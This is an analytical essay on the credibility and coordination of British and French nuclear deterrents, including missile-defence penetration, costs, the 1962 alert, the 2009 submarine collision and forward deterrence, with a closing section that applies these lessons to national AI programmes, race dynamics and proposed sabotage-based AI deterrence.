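The argument over whether small forces could penetrate missile defences returned in February 2026. In *Conventional Prompt Strike in European Military Power*, a paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, Kaushal (2026) warned that improved defences around Moscow could, within a decade, challenge Britain's and France's assured ability to retaliate. Russia is replacing the nuclear-armed interceptors of its A-135 system with the A-235, which is designed to destroy warheads above the atmosphere by hitting them directly. The mobile S-500 would add another layer of defence at altitudes of up to about 100 kilometres, and the older S-300V would provide the last layer.

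Several mediocre layers can add up to a good defence. Suppose a British submarine fires all of its roughly 40 warheads at Moscow, and each of three layers stops half of the warheads that reach it. The outer layer lets 20 through, the middle one 10 and the last one 5, so the defence stops almost 90 per cent of the attack. Kaushal compares this with Iran's two large missile attacks on Israel in 2024, when Israel and the United States intercepted about 90 per cent.

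But in the same example, five nuclear warheads would still hit Moscow, which is somewhat reassuring for Britain. Kaushal also expects the S-300V to have only a very limited chance against a submarine-launched missile. If the last layer of defence stopped nothing, ten warheads would get through. Iran's missiles were also slower than Trident's warheads, so Israel's success rate is a poor guide to how well Russia could intercept them.

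According to Kaushal, Chevaline's methods may work less well now because better radar could distinguish warheads from decoys and the A-235 might intercept a missile before it releases them. The radar point is plausible, but early interception is less so, since Trident releases its warheads early in the flight, usually long before interceptors based near Moscow could reach them.

The day after the press reported the paper, The Spectator's *Will Russia really be able to stop Britain's nukes?* (2026) objected mainly that Russia has too few interceptors. The A-135 is thought to have 60 to 70. Russia ordered ten S-500 units in 2021, but only one appears to be operational. American planners assume that even their own better systems need at least three interceptors per warhead. At that rate, Russia's 60 to 70 could engage 20 to 23 warheads, about half of one submarine's load.

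The Spectator weakens its objection by counting all of the roughly 120 British warheads available for operations. If only one submarine is at sea when war begins, Britain would have about 40 to fire. The objection still holds at that number for now, but it would be much weaker if Russia finished the S-500 programme and built many more interceptors. Kaushal's own summary, in The Telegraph's *Russia's air defences could shoot down Britain's nuclear missiles* (2026), was that Russia might not stop every missile, but that Britain could not be certain of getting "the required number" through.

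That required number depends on whether a force must meet the Moscow criterion. Russia's missile defences cover little beyond Moscow and leave St Petersburg open to attack. Under the Duff-Mason standard, Britain could threaten ten other cities and ignore Moscow's interceptors. But if Bondi was right that protecting allies requires a threat to Moscow, better defences there would weaken British and French promises to defend Poland or Estonia well before Britain and France themselves were at risk.

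Kaushal proposes using conventional missiles to make Russia use up its interceptors, or destroying its main missile-defence radar with hypersonic gliders, which fly too low for the A-235 to intercept. Such gliders are expensive. The American Dark Eagle costs an estimated $40 million per missile, although Kaushal thinks European manufacturers might cut the price of a similar weapon to about $10 million. Escalation is a greater problem, because a government that sees missiles destroying the radar that protects its capital has good reason to expect a nuclear strike next. In the earlier model, that expectation makes pre-emption attractive. Kaushal accepts that the attack would risk nuclear escalation, but argues that Russia might escalate anyway if it felt secure behind its defences.

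Age may be the more immediate problem. The Spectator points to worn submarine hulls, long refits, crew shortages and unusually long patrols. The first of Britain's Vanguard submarines entered service in 1994, and their Dreadnought replacements are due in the early 2030s. The earlier Polaris class served for 28 years.

### Who paid to keep the forces up to date

McNamara was right that obsolescence would recur. Every British system faced at least one serious technical challenge, and the government gave up two of them before they entered service.

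| British system | In service | Could it survive a surprise attack? | Could it get through the defences? |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-bombers | 1955–1982 | Only with enough warning to take off | Doubtful at high altitude by 1960, uncertain at low level |
| Blue Streak | Cancelled 1960 | No | Yes |
| Skybolt | Cancelled 1962 | Only if its bombers took off in time | Yes |
| Polaris | 1968–1996 | Yes, when at sea | Yes at first, but doubtful against Moscow by the mid-1970s |
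| Polaris with Chevaline | 1982–1996 | Yes, when at sea | Yes, by official estimates |
| Trident | Since 1994 | Yes, when at sea | Yes today, disputed for the 2030s |

Large forces became obsolete too. American bombers faced the same Soviet missiles, and the US Navy replaced Polaris sooner than Britain did. But a single technical failure mattered much more to Britain, because the United States had several kinds of weapon at once and could rely on the others while it fixed one. In *Britain's Strategic Nuclear Force* (Document 80/23, 1980), the Ministry of Defence admitted that the British force had "no insurance margin" and that Britain could not afford to re-equip as often as the superpowers.

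Britain found remedies, and they were cheapest when it bought them from the United States. Polaris cost some £330 million to acquire between 1963 and 1972, according to Hansard (1985), or very roughly £3.3 billion in 1984–85 prices. Keeping it useful, with Chevaline and new rocket motors, cost about £2 billion in the same prices, around 60 per cent of the acquisition cost. Britain needed the new motors partly because the US Navy was retiring Polaris, which left Britain to support an old missile alone.

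The government tried to avoid repeating this with Trident. In 1980 it estimated the capital cost at £4.5 billion to £5 billion over 15 years (Hansard, 1980), or around 3 per cent of the defence budget of the time. When the Americans moved to a newer version of the missile, Britain followed so that both navies would operate the same missile. The defence secretary told Parliament that the terms protected Britain completely from increases in development costs (Hansard, 1982). American taxpayers carried that risk, so the British price understates what Britain would have paid to develop an equivalent force alone.

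The costs are larger today. In 2015 the British government estimated that the four Dreadnought submarines would cost £31 billion, with another £10 billion held in reserve. It is also spending £15 billion on its warhead programme during the current parliament. France's 2023 military budget law provides €413 billion for 2024 to 2030, of which about 13 per cent, or some €54 billion, is for nuclear forces. These sums could pay for many troops and conventional missiles, so McNamara's complaint about spending still applies. Whether the money is wasted depends on how likely it is that Britain or France will have to deter Russia without American help.

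During the Cold War, the United States sold Britain missiles and also supplied most of its intelligence on Moscow's defences. In the years when the missiles from one Polaris submarine might not have penetrated those defences, American missiles could still have destroyed the city. Britain's weakness was therefore tolerable if the allies fought together, but not if the United States stayed out. Even then, the weakness may have mattered little, since the CIA found that Soviet planners hardly considered a separate British strike.

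## Running several nuclear forces side by side

Four months after McNamara called independent nuclear forces dangerous, the Cuban missile crisis probably brought the British force as close to war as it has ever been. The crisis is a fair test of McNamara's claim because the British government had to decide how ready to make its weapons while Washington was trying to control a confrontation with Moscow.

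### The British alert of October 1962

On 22 October 1962 President Kennedy announced that the Soviet Union was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba, and that the US Navy would stop more weapons from reaching the island. Two days later the US Strategic Air Command went to its second-highest state of readiness. Its commander addressed his officers over an uncoded channel, so Soviet listeners could hear him.

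Harold Macmillan wanted to avoid such visible measures. When General Lauris Norstad, the American commander of NATO's forces in Europe, raised the idea of a NATO alert, Macmillan turned it down and wrote in his diary that mobilisation had sometimes caused war. On the morning of 27 October, he told Sir Thomas Pike, the chief of the air staff, that he did not want Bomber Command put on alert, but that it should be ready to act if necessary.

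At one o'clock that afternoon Air Marshal Sir Kenneth Cross, the head of Bomber Command, ordered Alert Condition 3, a precautionary stage that he could order on his own authority. Stations armed more bombers and kept crews close to them. Britain also had 60 American-built Thor missiles, and 59 were ready during the crisis. Launching them required both a British and an American officer. Cross did not send the bombers to the scattered airfields they would have used in a war. It is unclear whether he went further than Macmillan intended, or how much he knew of what Macmillan had told Pike.

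American officers held the second key at every Thor site, so the US Air Force must have known that the missiles were ready. It probably knew about the bombers too, because the two air forces worked closely together. It is much less certain that the news reached Kennedy that weekend. He and Macmillan spoke often by telephone, but mainly about diplomacy. On 26 October Macmillan had even offered to immobilise the Thors if that would help the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to withdraw from Cuba.

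Moscow could not easily have seen what Cross was doing. The bombers stayed on their usual airfields, where a Soviet agent might have noticed extra weekend activity but little more. Historians have not established that Soviet leaders knew about the alert.

This episode gives some support to McNamara's view. Cross raised the readiness of his nuclear force hours after his prime minister had said he did not want an alert, and Kennedy may not have known this while he was deciding how to answer Khrushchev. Cross also faced the problem McNamara had described, because his bombers would survive only if they took off before Soviet missiles arrived. The alert was so discreet that it can have done little to deter anyone.

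But the most dangerous incidents that Saturday involved only the superpowers. An American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, Soviet forces shot down another over Cuba, and American destroyers dropped practice depth charges near a Soviet submarine that carried a nuclear torpedo. Macmillan had used his influence to prevent a NATO alert. The British government was at least as cautious as the American one in this crisis, although a crisis in the Caribbean is a poor guide to how a British prime minister would behave if Soviet troops were crossing Germany.

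### Sharing out the targets

British and American planners began coordinating their attacks several years before the crisis. When they compared target lists in the late 1950s, they found that every British target was also on the American list, and that each air force had assigned extra bombers to its main targets to be sure of destroying them. In a war, some crews would have risked their lives to bomb targets that had already been destroyed, or flown into the explosion of an ally's weapon.

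Under a 1958 joint plan, Bomber Command took responsibility for 106 targets: 69 cities, 17 bases for Soviet long-range bombers and 20 parts of the air defence system. British bombers were closer to the Soviet Union than those based in America, so they could attack first and clear a way through the defences. Britain later kept liaison officers at the American headquarters in Omaha that prepares nuclear war plans.

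A joint plan of this kind makes each ally's attack depend on the other's. If Britain stays out, American bombers meet air defences that British crews were supposed to have destroyed, unless American planners have kept a weapon in reserve for each British target. If the United States stays out, the British force needs a target list designed for fighting alone, which is why Britain kept a national list alongside the joint one. Britain is a separate decision centre in practice only if the prime minister has a usable national plan as well as the legal right to give the order.

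Much less is public about France. After it left NATO's military command in 1966, French and allied generals made agreements about how their conventional forces would fight together. In 1989 the American political scientist Richard Ullman reported that the United States had secretly helped French weapon designers, and that officials had also discussed coordinating targets. The French government has published nothing showing how far this went.

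Britain and France have discussed nuclear policy and doctrine regularly since 1992 through a Joint Nuclear Commission, according to *Reading between the lines of the new France-UK nuclear entente* (Allard, 2025). Their armed forces hold separate staff talks, and under a 2010 treaty both countries test the safety and reliability of their warheads at Epure, a laboratory in France. Neither navy learned from these arrangements where the other's missile submarines were.

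### The collision of February 2009

On the night of 3–4 February 2009, HMS Vanguard and the French submarine Le Triomphant ran into each other deep in the Atlantic. Each could carry 16 nuclear missiles, and together they had about 250 people on board. Nobody was hurt, and the reactors and weapons were safe. Le Triomphant returned to Brittany with a damaged sonar dome, and Vanguard reached Scotland with dents and scrapes.

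At first the French navy did not know what its submarine had hit. On 6 February the defence ministry announced a collision with a submerged object, probably a drifting container. The French and British governments acknowledged that two of their submarines had collided only on 16 February, after a British newspaper reported it. Hervé Morin, the French defence minister, explained that such submarines made less noise than a shrimp.

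Morin's explanation was partly reassuring, because if two of the world's quietest vessels can collide without either crew hearing the other in time, a Russian submarine would also struggle to find them. The collision therefore fits the claim that both countries have nuclear forces that could survive an attack, and much of the case for second decision centres depends on that claim.

It also shows that secrecy from allies carries its own risks. NATO navies routinely tell one another roughly where their attack submarines will be, to avoid accidents, but they guard the patrol areas of missile submarines much more closely. Two submarines moving at random through the Atlantic would almost never meet, but naval planners look for the same things, such as deep water, little shipping and conditions that muffle sound. If two navies each chose one of a hundred patrol areas at random, their submarines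 would be in the same area 1 per cent of the time. If both chose only from the same ten, the figure would rise to 10 per cent, although even submarines in the same area would hardly ever collide.

If the collision had happened while Britain was expecting a Russian attack, and Vanguard had sunk without sending a message, the prime minister might have concluded that Russia had destroyed it. The two navies could reduce this danger by agreeing to keep out of certain waters at certain times, without revealing exactly where any submarine is. But more people would know something about where each country's only submarine on patrol might be, and a spy in either navy could endanger both forces.

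### "Independent, but can be coordinated"

Britain and France promised much closer cooperation on 10 July 2025. Their *Northwood Declaration* (2025) says their nuclear forces are "independent, but can be coordinated", and sets up a steering group under the French presidency and the British Cabinet Office to coordinate nuclear policy, capabilities and operations. The governments also promised that both countries would respond to any extreme threat to Europe, a promise that Russian officials noticed.

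In their declaration, the two governments did not say that the response would be nuclear. Allard, who was on secondment from the French armed forces ministry when she wrote about the declaration, thinks the governments may now plan for crises that involve both arsenals, perhaps including joint targeting. She expects the first practical steps to concern submarines. The two navies could share intelligence, coordinate port visits, protect each other's submarines as they leave harbour and track the Russian vessels that hunt them.

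The French and British air forces moved towards nuclear cooperation sooner than the submarine fleets, at least in public. On 20 and 21 October 2026, French Rafale aircraft escorted by British Typhoon fighters took off from Saint-Dizier to simulate a nuclear strike over the Mediterranean. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *UK-France deepen nuclear defence ties in first joint exercise* (2026), the exercise, called Rummy, involved no nuclear weapons, and both countries keep "national decision making". An analyst in Ruitenberg (2026), *France, UK carry out joint airborne nuclear-strike exercise for first time*, called the exercise a revolution for French strategic air forces that had "always operated in complete autonomy". That overstates the change a little, because Italy had lent a tanker aircraft to a French nuclear exercise in 2022.

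The British aircraft in Rummy practised getting a French weapon to its target. Taking part gave Britain no say over whether France would use it. France could also fly such a mission with its own fighters, although British help might make it more likely to succeed.

### Forward deterrence by the end of 2026

Macron extended the same approach to countries without nuclear weapons in his speech at Île Longue, the French submarine base, on 2 March 2026. Under forward deterrence, allies can host French aircraft and support French nuclear operations with conventional forces. Macron asked, clearly expecting the answer no, whether the survival of France's closest partners could be at risk without affecting French vital interests. He did not list the partners or say what France would do for them. Tsiporah Fried of the Hudson Institute sees the speech as a turning point in France's posture that keeps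 the foundations of de Gaulle's doctrine.

Germany has gone furthest among the non-nuclear partners. On 16 July two Rafales and two German Eurofighters flew together. *French Rafales and German Eurofighters Conduct First Joint ‘Forward Deterrence’ Drill* (Satam, 2026) describes the flight as the two countries' first joint air activity under the policy. The next day Macron announced that a nuclear-capable Rafale had stayed temporarily at Nörvenich, an air base near Cologne. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, confirmed that German conventional forces would take part in a French nuclear exercise. *Backed by France, Macron sees Germany as nuclear-deterrence ‘vanguard’ in Europe* (Höller, 2026) cites a report that they would join Poker, a regular rehearsal of a French air strike, in September. But *Bundeswehr nimmt erstmals an französischer Nuklearübung teil* (n-tv, 2026) gave the impression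 that the exercise was already under way in July, perhaps because of the joint flight.

France and Sweden held their first joint nuclear-deterrence exercise in November, again without nuclear weapons (Ruitenberg, *France and Sweden hold first joint nuclear-deterrence exercise*, 2026). The Netherlands reached a cooperation agreement with France on 2 December, and Denmark signed one the next day (The Brussels Times, *Denmark and France announce nuclear deterrence pact*, 2026). By then ten European countries had joined in some form, up from nine in June, by Euronews' count (*Francia estrecha su cooperación nuclear con Dinamarca*, 2026).

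The Danish agreement shows how limited these arrangements still are. In Jyllands-Posten's *Danmark underskriver aftale med Frankrig om atomafskrækkelse* (2026), Prime Minister Mette Frederiksen promises joint exercises in early 2027 and better access to intelligence, but no nuclear weapons on Danish soil. She did not name the Danish units that would take part. In the joint statement, Statsministeriet's *Fælleserklæring om dansk-fransk samarbejde om nuklear afskrækkelse*, the two governments agreed to respect the independence of the French force and to complement NATO's nuclear mission, and they borrowed the Ottawa phrase about forces with "a deterrent role of their own".

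All this cooperation leaves Europe with the same two decision centres as before. A minister from one partner country said the French would let allies take part in their deterrent "as much as the Americans", according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by The Jerusalem Post's *France works with European nations to increase strength as nuclear deterrent*. The comparison is fair, because the allies cannot stop an American president either.

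The plans also assume that the United States stays involved. Névine Schepers's *Europe's Changing Nuclear Landscape* (Center for Security Studies, 2026) reports that French officials coordinated their position with American ones before Macron spoke. Schepers considers the policy a useful contribution, but not a substitute for the American guarantee if it collapses. Forward deterrence may therefore do more to persuade Moscow that France cares about Poland than to prepare Poland for a war without American help.

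### The danger of mixed signals

Each new arrangement gives European governments another way to signal to Moscow, and the signals may conflict. In *The Archipelago and the Umbrella*, published in September by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, Stokes (2026) argues that forward deterrence can strengthen European security only if Paris coordinates carefully with its NATO allies. Otherwise, Stokes expects fragmented signalling, friction over the bases and anxiety about the American guarantee.

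Suppose Russian troops are massing near Lithuania. Washington tells Moscow privately that it will keep its nuclear-capable aircraft at home if the troops withdraw. The same evening, France sends Rafales to Poland to show its resolve. Moscow may think that the Americans were lying, that France is about to act alone, or that the flight is only a warning. If it believes either of the first two, it may put its own forces on alert, and Washington may take that as a rejection of its offer.

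The uncertainty argument does not justify mixed signals. The alliance benefits if Russia is unsure which government would respond to a Russian attack, but not if Russia fears that one of those governments is about to strike when Russia has not attacked, which harms the alliance. In the earlier model of pre-emption, mixed signals can make Moscow think a launch is more likely without making it any better informed about what would follow an invasion.

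The way France has organised its talks makes such confusion more likely. According to The Jerusalem Post, France has negotiated with each partner separately, and the partners constantly compare what French officials have told them. In RUSI's *Europe Started Talking Nuclear Deterrence. Still Missing*, Aylin Matlé points out that nobody has explained how the French, British and NATO arrangements should fit together operationally. Britain is in the most awkward position because it plans with both NATO and France, which stays outside NATO's nuclear planning. If Washington decided against a nuclear response and Paris wanted one, British planners would need to know which set of plans to use.

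Ellison and Tielemans therefore want European governments to coordinate on crisis communication, reassurance and de-escalation as well as on credible deterrence against Russia. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, likewise called for Europe and Washington to send consistent messages, and found that European debates about deterrence were still fragmented and often contradictory. Others want more ambitious cooperation. Cameron (2026), in *How Feasible Is a European Nuclear Deterrent Without Washington?*, returned to a 2025 proposal for Britain and France to develop a nuclear umbrella for Europe together.

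### How much coordination is too much?

In 1963 Kissinger proposed that allies agree on their purposes but keep their final decisions separate, which is close to what Britain and France are now attempting. Whether this can work depends on keeping coordinated planning distinct from shared control. In coordinated planning, governments agree in advance on targets, patrol areas, timing and public statements, but each still decides alone whether to fire. Under shared control, neither can fire unless the other agrees, so London could not launch if Paris refused.

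Suppose, using the invented figures from earlier, that the United States stays out of a war, and Moscow sees a 15 per cent chance that Britain would respond and the same chance that France would. A strike by either country would do 20 units of damage. Each government also has a 0.001 chance per year of an unwanted launch.

| Arrangement | Chance of at least one response | Damage Moscow expects on average | Yearly chance of an unwanted launch |
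|---|---|---|---|
| Each decides separately | 28% | 6 units | About 0.002, or less if joint planning prevents mistakes |
| Each gives its own order, but they always decide alike | 15% | 6 units | 0.001, but both forces would fire |
| Neither can fire without the other's consent | 2% | 0.9 units | At most one in a million, if their mistakes are unrelated |

Shared control prevents almost all the accidents but also removes most of the deterrent effect. The 2 per cent figure is probably too low, because two governments that both had to consent would try to persuade each other. But the chance of a response could never exceed the chance that the more reluctant government would agree to it.

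In the middle row, the two governments always act together, so a response is less likely but does twice the damage, and the average stays at 6 units. The alliance loses no deterrent effect if Moscow weighs the total damage, but it loses nearly half if Moscow would find even one British strike intolerable.

The governments can make up the loss if planning together makes them more willing to act. In the example, if the chance of a joint response rose from 15 to 28 per cent, Moscow would face the same chance of some response as before and almost twice the expected damage. The Northwood promise may well have this effect. A prime minister who has told all of Europe that Britain would respond will find it harder to stand aside, and may be bolder with France alongside. But the promise could also make the two leaders less willing to act, if each waits for the other to go first.

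Some coordination between allies leaves their willingness to fire unchanged. An agreement to keep British and French submarines in different waters makes a collision less likely and leaves each government free to decide what to do in a war. A target plan that stops one ally's aircraft from flying into the other's explosions also preserves that freedom, as long as each ally keeps a separate national plan. These measures deserve priority because they reduce accidents and weaken deterrence very little.

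Shared warning systems are harder to judge. If French radar shows an attack and British radar does not, a call between the two governments could prevent a terrible mistake. But if both countries come to rely on the same satellites and software, one fault could mislead them both. The safest arrangement would let them compare independent sources before either acts, rather than merge everything into a single picture. Even then, the British prime minister and the French president would base their decisions on much the same information, so those decisions would probably become more alike.

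Dependence on allies can also unintentionally turn coordinated planning into partial shared control. If French aircraft need German tankers to reach their targets, Germany can stop the flight by grounding the tankers. France still has submarines and its own tankers, so Germany cannot prevent every French strike. But it might be able to prevent a limited warning shot from the air, and aircraft are the part of the French force that forward deterrence makes most visible. France could avoid this by using allied support without ever depending on it.

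When de Gaulle objected to the Nassau terms, he pointed out that a right to act alone is of little use if joint planning has left a country unable to exercise it. Britain and France can guard against this by rehearsing national operations as well as joint ones, and by letting Moscow see some of the rehearsals. A purely French exercise may suggest more strongly that France would make its own decision than one involving many allied aircraft, although the joint exercise is better evidence that France would fight for its neighbours.

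### What a new president could undo

Because the final decision stays with France, a French government could also abandon forward deterrence on its own. France elects a new president in spring 2027, and The Jerusalem Post reported in October 2026 that Marine Le Pen's far-right party was leading the polls. French officials kept the force entirely under French control partly to make forward deterrence acceptable to her party. *Macron's Nuclear Gamble* (Amélie Jaques-Apke and Lily Wojtowicz, 2026) treats the policy as a race to build a European deterrent faster than French politics can dismantle it.

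A new president could easily stop the deployments to allied bases and cancel the exercises. The agreements of December 2026 would probably not prevent this. Denmark's is a letter of intent, and even a treaty could not force a president to use nuclear weapons. Officials tend to keep doing what they have practised, so steering groups and shared routines might survive a change of government, but neither can do much to make a reluctant president's threat believable.

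Moscow can also wait for the election result. Suppose it thinks there is a 15 per cent chance that a president committed to forward deterrence would respond to an attack on Poland, and a 2 per cent chance that a president opposed to it would. If either is equally likely to win, the average chance of a response before the vote is 8.5 per cent. But if Moscow is in no hurry, it can test the alliance only if the opponent of forward deterrence wins, when it would face a 2 per cent chance of a response instead of the average.

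American policy can change after an election too, which is one reason Europeans want more than one protector. But having several protectors helps less if voters in several countries turn against foreign commitments at the same time. The allies would also be worse off if they had cut their conventional forces because they trusted a French promise that Paris later withdrew. Frederiksen and Merz have both presented French help as an addition to NATO's existing arrangements, so a reversal in Paris would harm Denmark and Germany less than if they had given up those arrangements in exchange for French help.

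## What carries over to independent AI programmes

A government that relies on French or American nuclear protection can at least see an election coming, but foreign users of the best American AI had no such warning in June 2026. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic, a leading AI developer, to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, the company switched off both models for all its customers.

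The order strengthened the case for governments to have their own AI, a case similar to the one Britain and France made for nuclear weapons. An AI decision centre would be a state or bloc that can build, run and direct frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems of the day) without another state's permission.

Independent AI programmes resemble independent nuclear forces least as deterrents. Britain can threaten to destroy several of an aggressor's cities, and the aggressor knows roughly what that means. A government with a frontier model could threaten to find flaws in an enemy's software and attack its power grid, but neither side could predict how much damage this would do. Demonstrating the weapon would also help the enemy repair the flaw. AI might improve a country's missiles or drones, but then those weapons would be the deterrent. The uncertainty argument is weak without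 a believable threat of great damage, because an aggressor then has little reason to worry about which of several governments might respond.

A national AI programme could still matter in other ways. It could compete to develop the most advanced systems, help to disable a rival's project, or keep AI services running after a patron withdrew them. A country could have one of these abilities without the others. One with skilled hackers might disrupt a rival's project without a good model of its own, and one that has downloaded a good model might keep using it without being able to build the next one.

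### What another competitor does to a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which n teams try to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so a team can make up for lower capability by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works properly.

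A team scores 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's does, and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. Here e stands for enmity. When e is 0, the teams do not care who wins, and when it is 1, they regard a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster. The maximum skill level, μ, determines how much skill matters. When μ is large, differences in skill usually outweigh anything a team could gain by neglecting safety.

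If no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, each team has a 1/n chance of winning. Lowering safety by a small amount ε raises that chance by ε ÷ μ, and winning is worth s × e more than letting a rival win. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at

s = μ ÷ (e × n)

or at complete safety if the result is above 1. With more teams, each is less likely to win, so each has less to lose by making its own victory more dangerous.

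The table applies the model's formulas to an enmity of 0.5.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster when skill matters little (μ = 1): two teams | Five teams | Chance of disaster when skill matters a lot (μ = 5): two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Extra teams usually make a disaster more likely. The exception is when skill matters a lot and teams know only their own capability, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one. Information about rivals can also be harmful. When skill matters a lot, a team that knows a rival is close behind will cut corners it otherwise wouldn't.

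When every team knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the runner-up divided by the level of enmity between teams, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose an American project leads a Chinese one by 0.4 and enmity is 0.5. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, and the chance of disaster is 20 per cent. A European programme would change nothing if it stayed behind the Chinese one, but if it came within 0.1 of the leader, the safety level would fall to 0.2 and the chance of disaster would rise to 80 per cent.

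In the nuclear case, by contrast, a small force can deter without catching up with a superpower's, so Britain did not have to race the United States. In the AI model, a second Western programme either trails so far behind that it has no effect or comes close enough to make the leader less careful. Armstrong and colleagues wrote about development teams, not allied governments, so applying their results to a European programme is an inference. They also assumed the same enmity between every pair of teams. The British government would presumably mind an American success much less than a Chinese one, and the model would then overestimate the danger of a British programme, although companies from friendly countries can compete fiercely too.

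The model also assumes that one winner takes everything and that a disaster destroys all the value for everybody. If several countries can develop advanced AI at about the same time and accept the result, teams have less reason to cut corners on safety.

### One optimistic government is enough

Governments may take dangerous decisions even when they are not racing. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) showed that if any member of a group can take an action that affects them all, and each relies on its own judgement, the action will be taken more often than is best for the group. This is true even when every member cares only about the common good, because estimates of the risk differ and the member that acts tends to be the one that has underestimated it most.

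Suppose three governments each have a powerful model and each is deciding whether to publish its weights, the numbers that would let anyone run it. Publication would be a serious mistake, but each government has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it safe. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one publishes is about 27 per cent. With five governments, it is about 41 per cent. Nobody can recall the weights once people have copied them, so the other governments' caution no longer helps much.

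The same calculation applies to mistaken nuclear launches, and this part of the nuclear argument carries over most directly. The problem may be worse for AI, because governments have rarely had to consider a nuclear launch, whereas an AI developer makes a decision of this kind every time it finishes a strong model. Several companies in one country may also be able to act without asking their government, so the number of AI decision centres understates the number of chances for a mistake. But developers that use similar tests may misjudge the same model in the same way, so their mistakes could be correlated.

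Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", which would discourage members of a group from acting alone. *The Unilateralist's “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an essay that disputes this advice, reports that they concede the historical record does not clearly support it. The lone actor is sometimes right, and a government might, for example, publish a software repair tool that more cautious governments had wrongly kept secret. Supporters of second nuclear centres likewise value a government that can act when the others wrongly hold back. Their argument is harder to apply to AI, because the benefit of a nuclear centre comes mainly from an adversary's fear that it might act, which doesn't require a launch.

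One reckless developer can undo much more than one cautious developer can achieve. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project, a group that models AI progress, expects the delay to postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

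The figure comes from a model of future progress, so it could be wrong by a lot. It is low partly because Anthropic is continuing its other research during the delay. A longer-lasting rule would have a larger effect. Anthropic has said that it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Using the same group's model of AI progress, Gould and Bostock (2026) found in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, by 37 days. During the wait, research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly less capable than the new one.

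Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take a slowdown of many years. The United States does not have that long a lead over China, so it would probably need an international agreement. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of the leading companies similarly wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace.

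Each new AI decision centre would add a government that must agree to a pause. If each government has an independent 80 per cent chance of agreeing, three will all agree about half the time and five about a third of the time. The Non-Proliferation Treaty faced a similar difficulty with France, which the treaty recognised as a nuclear state but which did not join until 1992. France's absence mattered less because the other states could still limit the spread of weapons. In an AI race, one frontier developer that keeps going may lead the others to abandon a pause.

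### Deterrence by sabotage

The best-known attempt to apply nuclear deterrence to AI is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. It proposes "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, which it compares to mutual assured destruction, the condition in which neither superpower can attack without being destroyed in return. Under MAIM, a state that tried to use AI to dominate the others could expect them to sabotage its project, perhaps by secretly corrupting a training run or physically damaging the data centres and power supply.

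The proposal depends on a belief that Wildeford summarises in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*: the first country to build superintelligence could use it to develop still better systems and new ways of fighting, and might end up dominating the world. A rival that believed this would have good reason to act before the project succeeded.

Sabotage of this kind is closer to pre-emption than to retaliation. A British submarine can still destroy its targets after an attack, but a saboteur has to act before the rival finishes, because afterwards the rival may be too strong to stop. The threat is therefore most useful for a limited time, which gives leaders a reason to act while the evidence is still unclear. Britain's V-bombers put its leaders under the same pressure.

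Critics have attacked several links in the argument:

- Three RAND researchers, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, assessed the idea as a way for the United States and China to compete safely. One of them returned to it in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* and wrote that the basic threat "just isn't credible", because neither country could carry it out without nuclear weapons.
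- A state must know how close a rival is to superintelligence before it can decide whether to attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is harder to observe than the proposal assumes.
- *The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* objects that the threats do not settle into a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no side could do better by changing only its own strategy. Uncertainty about what would trigger an attack would then make miscalculation more likely.

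*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies to Hendrycks's critics. It starts from the claim that no superpower would do nothing while a rival turned a lead in AI into a permanent advantage. It argues that states would be tempted to sabotage dangerous projects whether or not anyone recommended it, so it would be better to have measures that turn this temptation into stable deterrence. The claim about temptation is plausible, but it does not address the RAND criticism, which is about whether states would be able to carry out such sabotage.

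*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the proposal has some merit, because mutual deterrence would slow both sides while a race speeds them up. Slowing down would be useful if a catastrophe looked close. According to the paper, however, sabotage probably could not stop progress for good and could lead to military escalation. If AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack, the threat would depend on missile strikes alone, which the paper describes as dangerously unstable. Such protection would therefore make deterrence less stable, whereas hiding British submarines makes it more stable by reducing Moscow's temptation to strike first.

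What would happen if more states could sabotage a project is a further inference. Suppose China is building a system that threatens everyone, and each capable rival has an even chance of stopping it. If three rivals act independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is seven in eight, and China might decide not to try. But suppose each rival also has a 5 per cent chance a year of mistaking a harmless project for a dangerous one and attacking it. With three rivals, the yearly chance of at least one mistaken attack is about 14 per cent.

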